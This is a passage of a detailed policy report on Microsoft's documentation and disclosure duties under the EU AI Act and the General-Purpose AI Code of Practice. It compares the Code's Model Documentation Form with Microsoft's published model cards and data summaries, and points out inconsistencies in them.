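# Microsoft's transparency obligations under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

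## What did Microsoft sign, and what did Brad Smith say about it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to give those companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Microsoft signed the Code at the end of that month, committing to its Transparency chapter, which covers what information a developer must record about its models and who is entitled to receive it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told Reuters two weeks earlier that the company would probably sign.

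### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Some concern general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises the legal definition of a GPAI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Commission guidelines add a rough numerical test of whether training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

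The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Microsoft also distributes many models that it did not make. In April 2025 it said its cloud platform had more than 1,800 models, most of them open-source, such as those of the French developer Mistral. Hosting another company's model does not in itself make Microsoft the provider, so Microsoft's signature concerns the models it brings to market as its own and, in some circumstances, the changes it makes to someone else's.

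Article 53 of the Act requires providers of GPAI models to keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information to downstream providers, the companies that build a GPAI model into their own AI systems. For training data, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used. Article 55 adds requirements for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities are advanced enough to threaten public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. Latham & Watkins counted only a few such models in September 2025.

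### What the Code adds to the law

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has three chapters:

- Transparency explains how providers should document their models, and comes with a form for the purpose.
- Copyright gives practical steps for the copyright policy that Article 53 requires.
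- Safety and Security describes how providers of the most advanced models should manage systemic risk.

The Code is not legally binding, and a company that ignores it must still obey the Act. Signing changes how a company proves its compliance. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code as adequate for that purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office initially knows less about how it works. These differences are the basis for the Commission's promise that signatories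 will have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

A company that adheres to the Code can still be fined, as Latham & Watkins point out, though the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. A company can withdraw its signature at any time. It can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the easier route to compliance on that subject. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new text.

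Latham & Watkins went further and suggested that companies might use the Code to signal good intentions "without materially constraining their current practices". The firm argued that the drafters had removed the most contested obligation from the Copyright chapter, and that companies could sign some chapters and skip others. This argument is weaker for the Transparency chapter, which calls for specific information about each model.

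### The timetable

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, obtain access to models or order a recall began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that Microsoft first released in the EU in September 2025 therefore had to meet the rules from its first day. Microsoft can go without the required documents for a model released in spring 2025 until August 2027 without being in breach.

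The Code appeared only three weeks before the duties took effect, and the Commission acknowledged in its FAQ that signatories might need time to implement all of it. If a company had not fully done so straight after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a broken commitment. It would assume good faith and work with the company. Latham & Watkins noted that the Commission also promised full enforcement from 2 August 2026, so a signatory can hardly count on this leniency now.

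The Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law in force since 27 July 2026, has since amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, but did not change any of the dates above. Cooley (2026), another law firm, lists the GPAI duties and the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers as unchanged. In the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the articles on timing still give 2 August 2025 for the GPAI chapter and 2 August 2027 for older models.

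Two of the amendments affect Microsoft's position. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) rewords the provision on assessing codes of practice so that the Commission, after taking the AI Board's opinion, decides whether a code covers the legal duties. It also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would normally include Microsoft products that run on Microsoft models.

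### Smith's remarks and Microsoft's statement

Smith had made a general promise to obey European law before the Code was finished. On 30 April 2025, at a time of trade tension between Washington and Brussels, he announced five "digital commitments" to Europe on Microsoft's blog. In a passage headed "Respect for European laws", he conceded that "we don't always agree with every policy of every government", but wrote that Microsoft had complied with European laws even after losing in European courts. He named competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, "among others". He did not mention the AI Act or the Code.

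The same announcement was much more concrete about cybersecurity. Smith named three EU cybersecurity laws and a new senior executive who would be accountable for complying with them, and he said Microsoft would engage an independent auditor to verify its commitments. He made no comparable pledge about the AI Act. The April text is fair evidence of Microsoft's general attitude to EU regulation, but it doesn't cover what the company would disclose about its models.

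On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, Smith told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He added that Microsoft's goal was to find a way to be supportive, and that it welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry". In the story, Smith's forecast is conditional on Microsoft reading the text, and his remarks do not mention documentation or training data.

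The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, not in June 2024 as the Reuters story states. Article 53 of the Act requires Microsoft to publish a summary of its training content and adopt a copyright policy whether or not it signs the code. Foo writes that signatories will have to do these things, which could suggest that the duties come from signing.

Microsoft's signature became public on the morning of 31 July 2025, when MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported it and carried an official statement. A more widely circulated statement came from a LinkedIn post by Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, which CIO Dive (2025) quoted. Linde wrote that Microsoft had signed to "further build trust in Microsoft AI models", to support Europe's AI ecosystem and to demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU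 law". She also called the AI Act "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification". The quoted passage gives reasons for signing but names no model, document or date, so it adds nothing to the commitments in the Code.

Smith's known remarks on the Code all predate the signature, and in them he promised nothing specific on transparency. As of May 2026, his newest post on Microsoft's EU policy blog was from 21 July 2025, ten days before the announcement, and dealt with unlocking data for European commerce and culture. The titles of his 2026 posts elsewhere on the company's site, including one with Nakagawa on building AI responsibly, do not mention the Code. Titles are weak evidence, though, and he may have discussed the Code at an event or within a longer text.

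Smith came closest to commenting again in July 2026, when he complained to Fortune about "regulation without transparent or complete rules" in the United States (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). He wanted the rules themselves to be transparent. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said in the same interview, which The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026) also quoted. That preference for written rules is consistent with signing a detailed code, but Smith did not make that connection.

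### Where other companies stood

Meta refused to sign the Code on the same day that Smith gave his interview. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He argued that this would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He said 45 European companies had raised the same concerns. Meta must still comply with Article 53, but it has to satisfy the AI Office by other means, which requires more explanation.

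xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a middle course and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states the consequence: xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means".

Google, whose position was closest to Microsoft's, announced its decision a day earlier. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said it remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, pointed among other things to requirements that might expose trade secrets, an objection that directly concerns documentation duties. Linde's request for simplification was milder and did not single out any part of the Code.

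Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Microsoft was among about 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025. Microsoft was still on the list on 9 September 2026, when the list had 21 names plus xAI. The Commission's page does not explain the difference. Microsoft's entry has no restriction like the one noted for xAI, which indicates that Microsoft signed all three chapters. Signing the Safety and Security chapter does not show that Microsoft has a model with systemic risk, because the Commission also allows companies without one to sign it.

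Microsoft has also joined the optional Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Smith had welcomed this kind of direct contact with the AI Office in July 2025. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google among the members and dates the first meeting to the end of January 2026. The AI Office chairs the group, and members may comment on draft guidance (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*). The rules call for at least one meeting a year. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (CADE, 2026) reports that the group held its fourth on 17 July 2026, covering safety and copyright. The AI Office publishes the list of members and high-level summaries of the discussions,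 subject to commercial confidentiality.

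## What must Microsoft document, and who may see it?

The Transparency chapter contains one commitment, on documentation, and three measures that spell it out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) explains that the measures implement Article 53(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act, the duties to document models for the authorities and to inform downstream providers. Microsoft must keep a full record, known as the Model Documentation, of each GPAI model it places on the EU market. It must give different parts of the record to different recipients, but does not have to publish the record.

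### The three measures

Under Measure 1.1, Microsoft must have the Model Documentation ready when it places a model on the market. It must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when it releases a new version of the same model, and keep old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model's market release. For example, if Microsoft replaces a version of the documentation six years after the model's release, it must keep the old one for four more years.

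The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define broadly what counts as the same model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and includes any later development by the same provider. So if Microsoft updates a model it released before August 2025, the 2027 deadline for older models still applies.

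Under Measure 1.2, Microsoft must publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request information. Downstream providers are also entitled to a standard set of information about each model, and the *Model Documentation Form*, the Code's template for the record, specifies that they should receive it without having to ask. Companies that only intend to build on the model are entitled to it too.

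A downstream provider can also ask for more information. Microsoft must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, "save for exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define. The provider must need the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its product and to meet its duties under the AI Act. Microsoft may still protect its trade secrets. The 14-day limit does not apply to requests from the AI Office, which sets a deadline in each one.

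Measure 1.3 requires Microsoft to control the documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. It is the least specific of the measures, because it encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards without naming any. It does not call for an outside audit.

### No compulsory form and no routine filing

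Microsoft must keep information covering every item in the Form, but it can do so in any format. It does not have to fill in the Form itself and send it to Brussels, so the absence of a completed Form would not in itself show a breach.

Microsoft gives its documentation to the AI Office only on request. Under the current legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Code, the AI Office may request only the items in the Form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time.

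National authorities must request the documentation through the AI Office. Under the chapter, they would do so mainly when checking a high-risk AI system that another company has built on the provider's model.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can also request any information beyond the Form that the Commission needs to assess a provider's compliance. The Act's scientific panel can prompt such a request, and the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending it. If the AI Office never requests the Model Documentation, it will not see it and may not notice that something is missing.

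### What the Form covers

The Form has eight groups of items. Crosses next to each item show which of three audiences may receive it: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The table summarizes the items.

| Group | AI Office, on request | National authorities, through the AI Office | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it builds on, proof of authenticity | Same | Same, without proof of authenticity |
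| Architecture and size | Architecture, design choices, input and output types and limits, parameter count | Architecture, design choices, input and output types, size range | Architecture, input and output types and limits, size range |
| Distribution and licence | Channels used in the EU, licence, additional assets such as code | Channels used in the EU, licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, additional assets |
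| Uses | Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable or unsuitable systems | Same | Same, plus technical, hardware and software requirements |
| Training process | Main stages and methods, reasons for key choices | Same | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, selection, processing, screening, amount to two significant figures | Same, with the amount to one significant figure | Types, sources, processing |
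| Compute | Training time in days, number of operations to two significant figures, method of measurement | Range for training time, order of magnitude for operations, method of measurement | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model, methods of measurement | Same | Nothing |

Even the AI Office's version is a summary. The Form recommends 20 words on a model's architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training decisions. A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if it cannot make an estimate because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information. Microsoft would find it hard to use this option for models it trains in its own data centres.

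Downstream providers learn the least about training data. They see which broad sources the developer used, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, and how it cleaned and processed the data. The developer does not have to tell them how it obtained the data or screened it for illegal content and bias. A company worried about bias in its own product would have to make a further request under Measure 1.2 and show why it needs the information.

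The Form also has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. Oliver and Bommasani's text describes the Form's content as a minimum and states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Microsoft might therefore complete every field and still need to add material. The Safety and Security chapter covers the extra documentation for models with systemic risk.

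The Form's entries for model size and training compute show most clearly how it sets different levels of access. For example, a model might have 73 billion parameters (the numerical values it learns in training), and its developer might have used 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train it.

- The AI Office can obtain both figures to at least two significant figures.
- A national authority can learn that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters and that training took in the order of 10^24 operations.
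- A downstream provider receives the same size range and no compute figure.

Models of very different sizes can fall into the same range. A model with 110 billion parameters is in the same range as one with 490 billion, and the top range covers everything above a trillion.

### Which models the duties cover

The 10^23-operation test in the Commission's guidelines applies only to models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the computation used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 operations, but they can cover a model below the threshold if it is unusually versatile. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act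 authoritatively.

The duties still apply if Microsoft keeps a model inside its own products. When a provider builds its own model into an AI system and sells that system in the EU, the model counts as on the market. The same applies if the provider uses the model only internally, for processes that are essential to a service it offers to others.

The duties are narrower when Microsoft modifies another company's model. Microsoft becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If so, Microsoft must document the modification, including any new training data, but not the whole model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach this threshold. If one does and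 the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and Microsoft would take on the additional duties for such models.

Microsoft's customers face the same test when they modify a Microsoft model, but to apply it they need the original training compute, which the Form does not give to downstream providers. If a customer cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^23 operations for a model without systemic risk. For the 73-billion-parameter model above, the true threshold would be 8 × 10^23 operations, while the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^22, or 24 times lower. A customer could therefore take on a provider's duties only because it lacked the figure. Microsoft could prevent this by disclosing it voluntarily.

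Free and open-source models are exempt from the whole Transparency chapter unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The Commission reads these conditions fairly strictly, so a research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large users to obtain separate permission.

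A developer also can't use the exemption if it charges for access to the model, for instance by offering it only on its own paid platform. It can sell optional services alongside a freely available model. Microsoft could probably still rely on the exemption if it let anyone download a model under a permissive licence and also sold a hosted version.

An exempt model can be more transparent in some respects than one the chapter covers. The published information on its use must include at least its input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. However, the developer does not have to document the training process, compute or energy use, even for the AI Office.

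### The separate duty to publish a training-content summary

The training-content summary, which Microsoft calls a "Data Summary", is a different legal document from the Model Documentation. Point (d) of the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the summary, whereas the Transparency chapter implements points (a) and (b). The open-source exemption covers only (a) and (b), so providers of open-source GPAI models must still publish a summary and have a copyright policy.

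The summary and its template are both mandatory whether or not a company has signed the Code, as the European Commission states in its FAQ. A provider must publish the summary on its website by the time it places the model on the market, and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model publicly. If the provider later trains the model on more data and this affects the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

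The public summary and the Model Documentation overlap in subject but differ in detail. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires large companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. They don't have to identify individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of training data only as one of three very broad ranges. The AI Office can obtain the amount to two significant figures from the Model Documentation, which, unlike the summary, also covers the data used for testing and validation.

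The Commission made the summary public so that people outside the company could use it. Copyright holders are the main example, but the notice also mentions academic researchers and people whose personal data may be in the training set. The Model Documentation serves regulators and companies that build products. A thorough public summary therefore reveals little about whether Microsoft's Model Documentation is in order.

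### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

The main reason to keep the Model Documentation confidential is commercial. The full record would show a competitor how Microsoft trained a model, why it made its main design choices, and how much data and compute it used. *Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, secure the information they obtain, and delete it once they no longer need it. The stated aim in the European Commission's *Recital 167* is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Companies may also answer more fully if they do not expect their answers to leak.

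This argument is reasonable for the detailed entries on training, but much weaker for a model's release date, size range or acceptable use policy, which Microsoft must give to any company that intends to build on the model. Measure 1.2 encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation but doesn't require them to publish any.

Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that confidentiality could also obstruct regulators, because the Act sets a high bar for authorities that want information, while companies can claim trade-secret protection with little evidence (Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*). He cites a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. By his account, the court held that a company could not use trade secrets as a blanket reason for refusing disclosure, and that an authority or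 court had to weigh the interests case by case. He thinks companies should have to prove the specific harm that disclosure would cause.

Gauci's criticism is less convincing for the AI Office's access to Model Documentation. Under Article 53, trade secrets limit what downstream providers receive, but not the technical documentation for the authorities. The authorities are expected to obtain trade secrets and must keep them confidential, and Article 91 obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests. Microsoft could still dispute whether a particular request was strictly necessary, so some of the risk Gauci describes remains.

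Gauci also distinguishes between disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the public, and the Transparency chapter deals almost entirely with the first. The public can check whether Microsoft has published a contact point and read whatever it chooses to release about its models, but cannot see whether the Model Documentation was complete when a model was released, whether Microsoft has kept the old versions, or how it has answered the AI Office.

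Downstream providers are better placed because they can see whether their part of the documentation is adequate and whether Microsoft meets the 14-day limit. If they suspect an infringement, they can lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. But they cannot freely share what they learn, because the chapter's confidentiality rules bind everyone who receives information from the Form. Neither the chapter nor Article 91 requires the AI Office to announce that it has requested a company's documentation or to publish its view of what it received.

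## What has Microsoft published about its models since August 2025?

Since the GPAI rules began to apply, Microsoft has published data summaries for its own MAI models, along with model cards, which describe a model's design, uses, limits and tests. Together these documents contain most of the information that downstream providers are entitled to, and a few details that only the authorities could have demanded. They also contain errors, mainly about when a model reached the EU market and which Microsoft company developed it.

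### Microsoft's own account

In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft says it was "among the first providers" to release a GPAI model in the EU under the Code. Readers cannot check this claim because Microsoft does not name any other provider or give an EU release date. Microsoft also says it met its transparency obligations by publishing a data summary and a model card for MAI-Image-1, its first in-house image generator.

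The statement about obligations conflates two duties. The data summary fulfils a separate duty under the AI Act, and the Code's Transparency chapter does not require a public model card. A model card can give downstream providers some of the information they need, but it cannot prove that the full Model Documentation exists.

Microsoft also reports that it revised its templates for data summaries and model cards to take account of new regulation, naming the Transparency chapter and AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. A team of policy, legal and engineering staff reviews the documentation periodically, but Microsoft does not state how often, or what the team has corrected. Since January 2026 the company has also published 20 cards for applications and platform services. These may help customers, but the Transparency chapter covers only models.

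### MAI-Image-1's route to the EU

Microsoft announced MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and had added it to Bing Image Creator and a Copilot audio feature by 4 November. The model was not available in the EU at first, according to Windows Central's *MAI‑Image‑1 arrives on Bing* (2025). Digital Watch's *MAI-Image-1 arrives in Bing and Copilot with EU launch on the way* cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that EU availability was "coming soon".

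By contrast, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025), a blog post with an update dated 4 November, describes the model as available in all countries with access to Bing Image Creator and Copilot Labs, and makes no exception for the EU. Microsoft may have overlooked the EU when it wrote this, or edited the sentence later without changing the date.

The exact date of the EU release is unclear. Microsoft's transparency report links to a model card whose file name ends in "13-Nov-25". A provider must have its documentation ready when it places a model on the market, so a release in mid-November or soon after is plausible.

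The data summary for MAI-Image-1 is harder to trace. One of the report's endnotes has a link labelled as that summary, but it leads to the summary for Phi-4, a different Microsoft model. Another endnote gives a separate short link. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin maintains a list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, that covers 80 public summaries and 46 models whose summaries the researchers could not find. MAI-Image-1 is in neither group, although Microsoft chose the model as its main example of compliance.

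### Which Microsoft models the rules cover

Microsoft has confirmed that MAI-Image-1 qualified as a GPAI model. This report's classification of Microsoft's other models is inferred from the Commission's guidelines and the company's documents.

Microsoft develops the MAI models itself and does not let the public download them, so it is their provider and cannot use the open-source exemption. Because it released them after 2 August 2025, each one had to meet the rules from its first day on the EU market.

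Training MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, took well over the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 operations. Microsoft's page for the model in the Azure catalogue, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), lists a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so one pass through 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, 21 times the threshold. The true figure depends on how much of the data Microsoft used and how often.

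This estimate could help a customer that modifies the model. A third of it is 7 × 10^23 operations, whereas the substitute threshold for customers who cannot estimate the original compute is about 3.3 × 10^22. The Form does not give training compute to downstream providers, and the two figures Microsoft published partly make up for that.

Three smaller models reached the EU before MAI-Thinking-1, although they all build on it:

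- MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model, arrived on 2 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026).
- MAI-Cyber-1-Flash followed on 27 July (Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026)).
- MAI-Code-1.1-Flash came on 11 August (Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026)), one day before MAI-Thinking-1 itself.

If these models came from the same pre-training run as MAI-Thinking-1, they would all count as one model under the guidelines, and Microsoft would have had to document the shared training by 2 June. In the summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft describes MAI-Code-1-Flash as "based on MAI-Thinking-1", which makes shared training likely but does not show whether the models came from the same run.

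Anyone can download Microsoft's Phi models, which are small language models, most of them under the permissive MIT licence. They are therefore probably exempt from the Transparency chapter, but Microsoft must still publish a data summary for each one that counts as a GPAI model. The deadline is August 2027 for those released before August 2025, such as Phi-4. The earliest Phi models are probably too small to count, but Microsoft has published summaries for them anyway. Phi models account for 11 of the 20 Microsoft summaries on AIAL's list. The only Microsoft model that AIAL lists as missing a summary is VITRA.

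**MAI-DS-R1.** Microsoft made this model by further training R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This training is very unlikely to have used as much as a third of R1's original training compute, so Microsoft is probably not the provider of the modified model. Microsoft has published a data summary anyway, perhaps because of the California law.

**OpenAI's models.** AIAL lists OpenAI as the provider of the GPT models. When Microsoft builds one into Copilot, Microsoft is probably a downstream provider and can request documentation from OpenAI. Microsoft can be both a provider and a downstream provider in the same product. In November 2025, for example, Bing Image Creator let users choose between MAI-Image-1 and two OpenAI models. When Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model through Azure, customers who build on the model are also downstream providers. OpenAI has the duty to inform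 them, even if Microsoft passes on the documents.

### One model card compared with the Form

The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) is one of Microsoft's most complete model cards. The table compares this card and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) with the eight groups of items in the Form.

| Group | What Microsoft has published | What is missing, and who may receive it |
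|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model versions, release dates, EU release date | Proof of authenticity: authorities only |
| Architecture and size | Type of architecture, inputs, outputs and their limits, 20 billion parameters | Full account of design choices: authorities only |
| Distribution and licence | Azure AI Foundry and MAI Playground, "various product and service terms" | Specific type of licence: downstream providers as well |
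| Uses | Intended and out-of-scope uses | Specific acceptable use policy: all three audiences. Technical, hardware and software requirements: downstream providers |
| Training process | Brief description of the training method | Main stages and reasons for key choices: authorities only |
| Data | Types, sources and some processing | Amounts to one or two significant figures, details of screening: authorities only |
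| Compute | Start and end dates of training | Number of operations, method of measurement: authorities only |
| Energy | Nothing | All items: authorities only |

Microsoft is therefore allowed to withhold most of the missing information from the public and its customers. The card omits compute and energy figures, which is consistent with the Code, and the omission does not show whether Microsoft has recorded them for the AI Office.

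Microsoft discloses more than it must on some points. Downstream providers are entitled only to a size range, but the 2.6 card lists 20 billion "non-embedding" parameters, which exclude the part of the model that converts text into numbers. In March 2026, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) gave a range of 10 to 50 billion, and the company switched to an exact figure in June with its *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026). The 2.6 card also gives the training dates, 17 April to 22 July 2026 (96 days), although the Form requires training time only for the authorities.

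The gaps that matter to customers concern the terms of use. The entry for the acceptable use policy refers readers to the licence entry, which mentions only "various product and service terms" without linking to them, so a company has to look elsewhere to learn what it may do with the model. The missing hardware requirements matter less, because customers run the model on Microsoft's servers.

The card may also omit an earlier model that MAI-Image-2.6 builds on. Microsoft gives the same parameter count and training start date for MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.6, which suggests that the newer model continues the older one's training. But the only dependency Microsoft lists on the card is that the Flash version is an optimised form of 2.6. If 2.6 does build on 2.5, the AI Office and downstream providers are entitled to know.

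Microsoft published less detailed test results for MAI-Image-2.6 than for MAI-Image-2.5, although the Form has no field for them. For 2.5, it published scores in seven categories, based on human raters' preferences, and described several rounds of adversarial testing. For 2.6, it mentions the ratings without giving a score and describes safety as "broadly consistent with the prior model version". At the end of the 2.6 card, Microsoft promises to update it "as training completes", although according to the dates in the card, training had finished six weeks earlier.

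### What Azure customers can see

Companies that build on Microsoft's models will often start from the Azure catalogue, which can be less informative than the model cards. On the catalogue page *MAI Image 2* (2026), Microsoft filled the fields for architecture, context length and distribution channels with "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider and had supplied all three in the model card on another of its websites.

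The same phrase appears six times in Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, an undated document from the model's private preview. The affected fields include output formats and the acceptable use policy, both of which the Form lists as information for downstream providers. The card refers readers to a technical paper for the architecture and test results. This is not evidence of a breach, since Microsoft gives the model's EU release date as 12 August 2026, after the private preview began.

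The current catalogue page for MAI-Thinking-1 is better. It lists output type and length, total and active parameters, and uses that Microsoft considers out of scope, such as making legal, medical or employment decisions based only on the model's output. It also refers to languages "listed in §2.5", but has no such section. Microsoft may have taken the text from a longer document, possibly one it gives to customers.

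There is no public evidence of what customers receive when they ask Microsoft for more information. The chapter's confidentiality rules would prevent customers from freely sharing it, so the lack of examples does not show whether Microsoft answers these requests.

### The contact address and the name of the provider

Microsoft publishes an e-mail address for questions about the AI Act, MSFTAIActRequest@microsoft.com, in the data summaries for its MAI models, including *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (March 2026). Because the summaries are on Microsoft's website, listing the address there probably satisfies the duty to publish contact details.

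The e-mail address is easy to miss. It appears in the field for the authorised representative's name and contact details, with no explanation that downstream providers can use it to request documentation. The MAI-Image-2.6 model card lists a postal address in Dublin but no e-mail address, so a customer who reads only the card would not find it.

Microsoft also names different companies as the developer of the models in different documents. In the data summary for 2.6, it names Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, but in the model card it names Microsoft Corporation, the American parent, and lists the Irish company as its authorised representative. The difference matters because the AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint such a representative, while a provider established in Ireland would not need one. Microsoft still named the Irish company as developer in the card for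 MAI-Image-2, so it seems to have changed the developer named in its model cards by June 2026 but not in its data summaries.

### Dates that do not match

The table lists the EU release dates given in each image model's card and data summary. These dates show how well Microsoft keeps its public documents up to date.

| Model | First release | EU date in the model card | EU date in the data summary |
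|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | 19 March 2026 | No separate date | "Coming soon" |
| MAI-Image-2e | 14 April 2026 | "Coming soon" | Card links to the MAI-Image-2 summary |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 | "Coming soon" |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Card links to the MAI-Image-2.5 summary |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 14 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 |

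Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) was last updated on 31 May, two days before the EU release, so "coming soon" was correct when Microsoft wrote it. But Microsoft still relied on the summary in July, linking to it from the *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026), even though the summary does not mention the Pro version. The summary also gives its version date as 19 March 2026, before training of MAI-Image-2.5 began in April. The MAI-Image-2 summary has the same date, so Microsoft probably reused that file and forgot to change the date.

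The documents for 2.6 give the same EU date, which is an improvement, but one link in the card still leads to the summary for 2.5. For MAI-Thinking-1, the preview card gives a training cut-off of July 2025, but the data summary describes web data collected until December 2025 and other datasets from as late as July 2026. The card may describe an earlier version of the model.

Most of these errors are clerical. They suggest that Microsoft's periodic review misses simple mistakes in public documents, but they do not show that the confidential Model Documentation is wrong.

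It is unclear whether Microsoft released MAI-Image-2 in the EU in March 2026. The model card has one field for the release date and the EU date "if different", and Microsoft entered only 19 March, which implies that the EU release took place the same day. In its *MAI-Image-2e (Efficient) Model Card* (2026), Microsoft used the same field to state that the EU release was still to come. When the Dublin researchers checked the summary for MAI-Image-2 on 21 July, it was still the version of 19 March, according to AIAL's *MAI-Image-2* (2026). If the model did reach the EU in March, that summary was wrong for at least four months. Microsoft did not yet owe anyone in the EU a summary or Model Documentation for the model if it was never released there.

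## How good are Microsoft's training-data disclosures, and has the EU acted on them?

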